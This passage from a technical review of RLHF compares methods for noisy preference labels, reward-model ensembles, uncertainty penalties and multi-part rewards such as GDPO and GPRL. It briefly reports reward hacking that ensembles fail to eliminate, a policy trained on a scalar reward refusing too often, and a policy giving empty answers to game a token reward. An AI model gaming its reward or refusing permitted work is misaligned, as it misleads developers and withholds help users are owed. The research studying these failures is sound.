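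| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| PPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| PPO, reward model with smoothed labels | 0.87 |
| PPO, reward model with robust loss | 0.94 |

The correction helped both PPO and DPO, but only DPO recovered fully. Smoothing improved PPO and made DPO slightly worse. The task was easy, with rewards close to their maximum and data limited to pairs with a clear difference, so DPO's full recovery doesn't mean that 40% noise would be harmless elsewhere.

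On HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the true flip rate, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. For GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The gains over DPO are modest and have no margins of error, but they come from real labels.

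### Flip rates that vary between examples

People are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. They use a logistic model of three properties: the lengths of the answers, how unpredictable the policy finds them, and the policy's own implicit scores. If $p$ is the policy's predicted probability that the labelled answer is better, the loss is

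$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether someone chose it correctly or a flip produced it. The push towards the labelled answer becomes

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}\,(1-p),$$

where $1-p$ is the push in ordinary DPO. Suppose the flip probability is 0.2 and the policy gives the labelled answer only a 1% chance of being better. DPO pushes with a weight of 0.99 and robust DPO with 1.32, whereas this loss pushes with 0.03, in effect ignoring the label. At a flip probability of 0.5 the push is zero, and above that it reverses. Unlike the robust loss, this one can't fall without limit.

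The weakness of modelling flipped labels is that the data don't directly show which labels are wrong. If 62% of labels on similar pairs favour one answer, the true preference could be 62% with no flips, 70% with a flip probability of 0.2, or 80% with a flip probability of 0.3. Separating these cases depends on the assumptions built into the policy and the flip model. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither condition holds at the start, so they first train the flip model using what the policy has learned early on, then alternate between training the policy and training the flip model.

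They tested the method, Flipping-Aware DPO, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, where preferred and rejected answers differ much more clearly. The table shows results for Pythia-1B before and after flipping 40% of the labels. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's implicit scores rank correctly. Win rates are against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy, 0% and 40% flipped | UltraFeedback win rate, 0% and 40% flipped | HH_Golden win rate, 0% and 40% flipped |
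|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2%, 51.9% | 67.0%, 64.4% | 87.0%, 26.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2%, 53.9% | 66.7%, 67.1% | 88.4%, 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1%, 47.7% | 65.6%, 57.8% | 77.3%, 54.1% |
| Flipping-Aware DPO | 73.1%, 70.8% | 66.9%, 69.8% | 88.7%, 78.6% |

Larger models also benefited. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for the best alternative method, and Mistral-7B reached 59.0%, compared with 45.0%.

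The simulated flips favour this method, though. A logistic model of the same kinds of properties flipped a label whenever its output exceeded 0.8. The flips therefore followed a rule that another logistic model could learn, and human mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. Even when Xu and colleagues made the test harder by letting their method use only length, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%.

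Without added flips, the new loss improved accuracy but made no clear difference to win rates. On UltraFeedback its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO, a difference well within sampling error for 1,000 prompts. In one setting on HH_Golden, with 20% of labels flipped, omitting the flip model's initial training lowered the win rate from 82.9% to 53.2%.

### How far do reward models disagree?

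Even with correct labels, a limited dataset leaves some scores uncertain. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models (an ensemble) and comparing their scores. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) did this with ten versions of a reward model based on Gemma-2B, trained on about 50,000 comparisons.

On RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for the same preferred answer was mostly between 3 and 14. The median variance for chat answers was 3.81, which is a standard deviation of about 2. A shift of that size in the score is enough to turn an even split into an 88% preference.

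Some of this variance may come from harmless differences in offset, so Banerjee and Gopalan also measured the gaps in score between preferred and rejected answers, where offsets cancel. The gaps varied too, so the models disagreed about preferences and not just offsets.

Banerjee and Gopalan made the ten models by training one complete model, freezing everything except its last layer, and training ten versions of that layer, with 2,048 weights each. This takes little more computing than training one model, but all ten scores depend on the same internal representation of an answer. If that representation contains no sign of a factual error, none of the ten final layers can detect it.

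### A KL penalty weighted by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan use the variance to decide how far the policy may move. Instead of limiting the ordinary KL divergence, they limit

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance of the score. They intend this to make changes to uncertain responses more expensive, but the effect depends on the direction of the change. Suppose two responses have variances of 1 and 9, and the reference model gives each half the time. Raising the uncertain response's probability to 0.6 costs 0.90. Lowering it to 0.4 costs −0.69, so the policy earns a bonus for avoiding that response even if the two scores are equal.

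Their formula for the best policy is also wrong unless all the variances are equal. It multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated score, and so favours responses with a high ratio of score to variance. But this ratio depends on the arbitrary level of the scores. Responses with scores of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1 have ratios of 0.5 and 1. Lowering both scores by 3 changes the ratios to −0.25 and −2, which reverses the formula's preference. Solving the problem correctly gives

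$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\hat R(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1,$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A shift in all the scores shifts $\lambda$ by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged.

The PPO experiment doesn't depend on that formula. Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 to write up to 10 tokens after the opening words of a film review, using a penalty weighted by the standard deviation. They trained four policies with each of the ten reward models, 40 in total, and another 40 with ordinary PPO. They adjusted the penalties so that both sets moved equally far from the starting model, then scored the results with a larger reward model.

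| Policies | Mean score | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighted penalty made results more consistent but removed four-fifths of the average gain. The experiment also suggests that it made policies more likely to end up worse than the starting model, contrary to a theorem that Banerjee and Gopalan use to partly justify the method. If the scores roughly follow normal distributions, about 39% of the variance-weighted policies would fall below the starting model's mean, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The worst failures would be milder, however, with the bottom 5% scoring below 0.04 instead of below −0.06.

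The paper also compares its method to the Sharpe ratio, which in finance is an investment's extra return divided by its standard deviation. Dividing each method's average gain over the starting model by its standard deviation gives about 0.6 for ordinary PPO and 0.3 for the weighted version. The method did much better in a simulation with independent normal errors and variances from 3 to 100, where it kept the same average return and cut the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04. It had little effect when the variances ranged only from 70 to 100.

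### Replacing the score with a distribution

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead lowers the reward itself. It treats the score as a probability distribution $p(r \mid x,y)$, which could come from an ensemble or from a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance. Imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a less favourable one, $Q$, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

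$$\tilde r = \inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each score's probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale, which shifts weight towards low scores. If the original distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

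Suppose $\beta = 0.5$. A response with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a cautious reward of $2.0 - 0.25 = 1.75$. Another with a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0 gets $2.3 - 1.0 = 1.3$. If these are the only two options and the reference model produces them equally often, the policy chooses the first response 35% of the time when trained on the means and 71% of the time when trained on the cautious reward.

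The paper also derives a reward from Bayesian inference, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a normal distribution equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. That version would give the two responses rewards of 2.25 and 3.3, so uncertainty would raise a response's reward. The caution therefore comes from assuming an adversary, since treating the score as a distribution doesn't make training cautious by itself.

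Earlier rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the cautious reward, which approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean gives the cautious reward exactly when the scores are normally distributed. For other distributions it can be badly wrong, such as when eight models score a response 3 and two score it 0.

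| $\beta$ | Exact cautious reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation gives a value far below the lowest score from any model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out this problem but still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because they provide too little information to estimate the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

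The paper presents the formula as a way to avoid tuning the variance penalty, since $\beta$ is already the weight of the KL penalty. But it acknowledges that caution about scores and closeness to the reference model are separate aims, and that it uses one value for both only for simplicity. With Banerjee and Gopalan's median variance of 3.81, the deduction is 3.8 points at $\beta = 0.5$ and 19 points at $\beta = 0.1$. The deductions would cancel if every response to a prompt had the same variance, but if the variances differed by a few points, the resulting differences in deductions would outweigh most differences in quality.

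If one reward model in an ensemble consistently scores 4 points lower than the others, taking the lowest score nearly always means using that model's score, so the ensemble acts like a single reward model. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before taking the lowest would prevent this.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* contains no training experiments, so it is unknown whether its formula works better than a tuned penalty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a related method in which one reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. During reinforcement learning, the method compares each new response's score distribution with those of recent responses and lowers the reward when the uncertainty is high. Because the comparison uses only recent responses, a policy that drifts slowly might make unfamiliar answers look familiar.

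### When the models agree and are wrong

All these uses of an ensemble assume that reward models disagree where they are likely to be wrong. But models trained on the same data can make the same error, and their disagreement reveals only the errors they don't share. If each model's error consists of a shared part and an independent part, averaging ten models reduces the variance of the independent part by 90% and leaves the shared part unchanged.

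In the length example, the reward model learned from short answers that every extra 100 words adds 2 points. Suppose ten such models learn slopes with a standard deviation of 0.1 points per 100 words. Their scores for a 400-word answer average 9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, although the true score is 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the cautious reward is 8.91. The scores vary more for longer answers, but the deduction would put a 400-word answer below a 200-word one only if $\beta$ were less than 0.01.

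Disagreement also doesn't identify doubtful labels very well. Wang and colleagues found that their ten models disagreed least about pairs of middling strength and most about pairs at both extremes. The gap in scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 for the two similar replies about running and 0.99 for the pair about the singer's address. All ten models scored the replies about running as nearly equal, but they differed over how much better the refusal was in the other pair. A penalty based on this disagreement would therefore be larger for the pair with the clearer answer.

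Shared errors are an even bigger problem when models vote on labels, because a label is reversed when the models agree that it is wrong. If all ten models favour long answers, they will vote against labellers who preferred a short one. Reversing those labels removes the examples that could have corrected this bias in the next reward model.

Experiments suggest that ensembles have a limited benefit. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that cautious ways of combining scores reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and PPO, but found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking and that their members can fail in the same way. Using the lowest score could also do worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

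More varied models should share fewer errors, which is a reason not to save computation by training only the last layer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites another option, a 2026 study by Xu, Lu and colleagues that sends cases to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. That could correct uncertain scores, but the 400-word answer might never reach the stronger model, because all ten reward models would give it about 9 with high confidence.

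## Would a reward with several parts do better than one number?

A reward made more conservative when the score is uncertain is still one number per response, and so is a reward built from comparisons. In a group of eight images, Pref-GRPO compares each image with the other seven and reduces the results to one win rate. A rubric reward adds the scores for its criteria into one total. A helpful but unsafe answer and a safe but useless one may both total 5, and training then treats them as equals.

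Training can instead keep a score for each aspect of quality, normalise each one separately and add them into a single number only at the end. This can change the update, because normalising the scores before adding them gives a different result from normalising their sum.

### Separate rewards for separate aims

The simplest version gives each aim, such as helpfulness or safety, its own reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with chosen weights, and then divides the total by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch.

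Suppose two answers can each earn one point for being correct and one for being short. GRPO on the total scores gives them advantages of ±0.71, whether the better answer leads by two points or one. GDPO gives ±1.41 for a two-point lead and ±0.71 for a one-point lead, before it normalizes across the batch.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that adding rewards before normalising them can also amplify noise when two aims conflict. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness and 4.01, 3, 2 and 1 for safety. The totals are 5.01, 5, 5 and 5, so GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 because of a difference of 0.01. If training normalises each reward before adding, no sum is larger than 0.004, and the batch step keeps the sums small as long as other prompts have clearer differences.

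Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In the last two rows, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
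| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and length, but when the two rewards were independent, both methods made answers shorter but less accurate. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long. Liu and colleagues explain that the model optimizes for the easier aim almost regardless of its weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, so the rule for combining the rewards mattered more than their weights.

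### A preference model with several dimensions

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) doesn't need developers to name the aims. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, take the parts from a General Preference Model, which learns them from ordinary comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced this model. It describes each response by $k$ pairs of numbers, $(a_l, b_l)$ for $l = 1, \dots, k$. In dimension $l$, response $i$ has the following score against response $j$:

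$$s_l(i,j) = b_{l,i}\,a_{l,j} - a_{l,i}\,b_{l,j}.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s_l(i,j)$. The predicted probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$ is $\sigma\big(\sum_l \lambda_l\, s_l(i,j)\big)$, where $\lambda_l$ is the weight of dimension $l$. If there is one dimension of weight 1 and every $a$ equals 1, the sum is $b_i - b_j$, the Bradley-Terry score gap.

When $a$ varies too, the model can represent a cycle. If each pair of numbers is a point on a circle of radius 1, then $s_l(i,j)$ is the sine of the angle between the two points. The three answers in the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, can sit 120° apart, which gives each a score of 0.87 against the one it beats. With a weight of 0.8, the model predicts a probability of two-thirds for each preference, matching the votes, while the best Bradley-Terry fit predicted one-half.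 On a test of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for their model, while Bradley-Terry scores did no better than guessing.

The model scores each response separately, so eight responses need eight passes instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But its scores can't reflect details that stand out only in a side-by-side comparison.

A reward that represents a cycle can also fail to represent a clear winner. Suppose people prefer a fourth answer, D, to all three answers in the cycle. In a single dimension, D's scores against three points 120° apart always add up to zero, so D can't beat them all. More dimensions solve this case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with such a winner. The paper adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to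 the cyclic part, so D can win if its score is high enough. With a small Gemma model, this hybrid improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23%.

### How GPRL turns the dimensions into an update

For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses and the frozen preference model describes each one. GPRL then averages each response's scores against the others, separately in each dimension:

$$\hat s_l^{(i)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_l(i,j).$$

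It normalises these averages within the dimension and adds up the results:

$$A_l^{(i)} = \frac{\hat s_l^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(\hat s_l)}{\operatorname{std}(\hat s_l)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l\,A_l^{(i)}.$$

The total $A^{(i)}$ replaces GRPO's advantage, and the clipping and KL penalty stay the same. The preference model can set the weights $\lambda_l$ separately for each prompt, but the main experiments used three dimensions with a fixed weight of 1 each, so they don't test prompt-specific weights.

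This example with two dimensions shows why the order of the steps matters.

| Response | Average in dimension 1 | Average in dimension 2 | Advantage if added first | Advantage in GPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.06 | 1.23 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.79 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.41 | 0 |
| D | −0.60 | −0.02 | −1.41 | −1.79 |

Adding the two dimensions first favours A, because dimension 1 varies ten times as much as dimension 2. GPRL gives both dimensions the same spread, which favours B. This is an improvement if the small differences in dimension 2 reflect something people care about, but a mistake if they are scoring errors.

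With one dimension of weight 1, GPRL reduces to GRPO. If $R_i$ is the single average $\hat s_1^{(i)}$, the sum's only term is $R_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, which is GRPO's advantage with $R_i$ as the reward. This reward is still relative, because it depends on the other responses in the group. It also differs slightly from a Bradley-Terry score. GPRL's preference model fixes the overall length of each response's description at 1, so with one dimension all the responses lie on a circle, where preference cycles remain possible.

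When a preference model represents a cycle, the policy could keep moving around it even though the model never changes. If a group contains A, B and C once each, every average is zero and GPRL makes no update. If the group contains six copies of B and one each of A and C, A's advantage is 2 and C's is −2, so the policy moves towards A. Once it mostly writes A, the same calculation favours C, and after that B. Equal Bradley-Terry scores would not push the policy towards any of the three. The KL penalty would dampen the cycling, and Umer and colleagues don't report whether it happens. Huang and colleagues start training with the scalar part and bring in the cyclic part gradually, which they say makes training more stable.

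### What did the extra dimensions add?

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with 8 responses to each prompt. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a General Preference Model on the same public comparisons. SPPO trains the policy on win rates in rounds. The table shows results after three passes with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
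|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, no reward model | 44.70% | 8.03 | 37.05 |
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 42.55% | 8.02 | 36.14 |
| SPPO, General Preference Model | 39.45% | 8.12 | 35.21 |
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry | 41.92% | 7.69 | 35.41 |
| GPRL | 56.51% | 8.33 | 37.98 |

GPRL beat GRPO by 14.6 points on AlpacaEval, with answers that were 15% shorter. It beat SimPO by less than one point on WildBench. GRPO had passed its peak by the third pass, so comparing each method's best checkpoint would show a smaller gap between GPRL and GRPO. The results have no margins of error, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on AlpacaEval.

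Two of the paper's control experiments help to separate the causes.

| Version | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% |
| GPRL, three dimensions, one shared standard deviation | 52.34% |
| GPRL, three dimensions, a standard deviation for each | 56.51% |

With equal weights, dividing all three dimensions by the same number gives the same relative advantages within a group as adding them first. The middle row is therefore close to ordinary GRPO with one number per response, yet it accounts for 8.1 of the 12.3 points gained by going from one dimension to three. Keeping the dimensions separate until after normalisation adds the other 4.2 points and makes answers 24% shorter. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better preference model rather than from combining the dimensions later. Some of the 8.1 points may also come from larger steps, because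 GPRL doesn't rescale the total. If the three dimensions are uncorrelated, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1.73 instead of 1, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

Using separate dimensions alone didn't prevent a later decline. GPRL also has a controller that tracks each dimension's share of the total variance. If the shares move too far from their starting values, the controller lowers the weights of the dimensions that have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. With three equal shares at the start, the default threshold of 0.2 corresponds to one dimension growing from a third of the variance to about 64%.

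| Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

The controller has a large benefit over five passes, but the reason is not fully explained. Without the controller, drift at the end of the third pass was 0.11, too low to trigger a controller with a threshold of 0.4, yet adding one with that threshold improved the result by 2.8 points. The drift may have been higher earlier in the run, or part of the difference may be chance. The controller also relies on the preference model's own scores, so it can't detect an error that inflates every dimension equally.

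### Can feedback in words replace the score?

Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2025, replace the scalar reward model with a language model that rewrites answers. It trains on ordinary comparisons. Given a rejected answer $y_l$, it learns to write the preferred one, $y_w$, and given the preferred answer, it learns to repeat it:

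$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \log P(y_w \mid x, y_w).$$

PPO can't use the rewritten text directly, so Zhou and colleagues convert it into a score for each token in the policy's answer. Each token earns +1 until the answer first differs from the rewritten text. After that, the reward model predicts each next token from the policy's own text, and a token earns 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

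In the paper's example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the policy's answer begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need". Each word of the first sentence earns +1. "If" earns −1 because the rewritten answer differs there, "you" earns 0, and "need" earns −1 because the reward model predicted "don't". A scalar reward model would give the whole answer a single score.

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on safety and on two summarisation tasks. The table gives results for Llama2-7B after training on safety preferences. A separate reward model measured helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared the safety of the trained model's answers with that of the starting model's answers.

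| Training | Helpfulness score | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.65 | 50% |
| PPO, scalar reward | −12.23 | 60% |
| PPO, token rewards added into one number | −8.22 | 64% |
| PPO, token rewards | −4.03 | 81% |

The scalar reward made the policy refuse too often, which made it much less helpful and only slightly safer. Token rewards avoided most of the loss in helpfulness. On dialogue summaries, ordinary PPO lengthened Llama2-7B's answers by an average of 17.4 in the paper's length measure, while token rewards barely changed their length.

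Across both models and all three tasks, PPO with token rewards had an average win rate of 76.9% against ordinary PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the same token rewards were added into one number per answer, the average was 73.5%. As with GPRL, most of the improvement here remained with a single number, so it probably comes from what the reward model learned. Keeping the token rewards separate mattered much more for helpfulness in the safety test.

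The method also makes systematic errors. A good answer can differ from the rewritten one at the second word and earn no positive reward after that. The +1 and −1 rewards must also be weighted against each other. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive rewards, Llama2-7B gave an empty answer 86% of the time, because an empty answer can't contain a wrong token.

### The weights have to go somewhere

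A policy-gradient update has only one direction for each sampled response, the one that makes it more likely. Every part of the reward multiplies that same direction:

$$\sum_{l}\lambda_l A_l\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \Big(\sum_l \lambda_l A_l\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The bracket on the right is one number, so two responses with the same total get the same weight in the update, however much their parts differ. With token rewards, each token has its own number. Late compression changes how training calculates the number, but someone still has to decide how much each part counts.

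Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL gives a lower advantage to a response that gains in one dimension if its weighted losses in the others are larger. They contrast this with a scalar reward that scores such a response higher. But a scalar reward equal to GPRL's weighted sum would also score it lower, so the protection against such responses comes from the choice of parts and weights.

Normalisation also changes the effect of the weights developers choose. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation for the prompt. Suppose half of 16 answers are correct and one is too long. The standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so with equal weights, length counts about twice as much as correctness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise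 calls GDPO a form of implicit weighting, and argues that conflicting aims still interfere with each other in the gradient.

When a reward has several parts, whatever they share is counted more than once. If two of three equally weighted rewards always agree, their shared aim has twice the weight of the third. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by removing the correlation between rewards before adding them. With weights of 1 and 0.3, their correction gives the lighter reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, training lowered the formatting reward, the lighter of the two, from 0.67 to 0.13. With three or four rewards, the method achieved a training reward nearly 4% higher than GDPO's but didn't improve accuracy on new problems.

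Putting the rewards in a fixed order of priority avoids some of these problems. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), when the main reward favours one response and disfavours another, a secondary reward can't reverse their order. Developers still have to decide which reward is the main one.

More parts can reduce noise if their errors are independent. A score whose errors vary as much as true quality has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and the sum of three such scores has a correlation of 0.87. Parts trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, which makes the gain smaller. A useless part makes the total track quality less closely, because normalisation gives that part full weight. Adding one part of pure noise to a perfect score lowers the correlation with quality from 1 to 0.71, and adding three lowers it to 0.5. When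 Umer and colleagues increased the number of dimensions in GPRL from three to six, its result on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 56.51% to 55.74%. They suggest that the extra dimensions picked up noise because the comparisons contained only a few distinct aspects of quality.

Separate rewards for named aims also need their own labels or checkers, but they let developers see a conflict that a total would hide. In the earlier example, the four answers look equally good because their totals are all about 5. The separate scores show that every gain in helpfulness came with an almost equal loss in safety, so developers have to choose between the two aims or find answers that do well on both.
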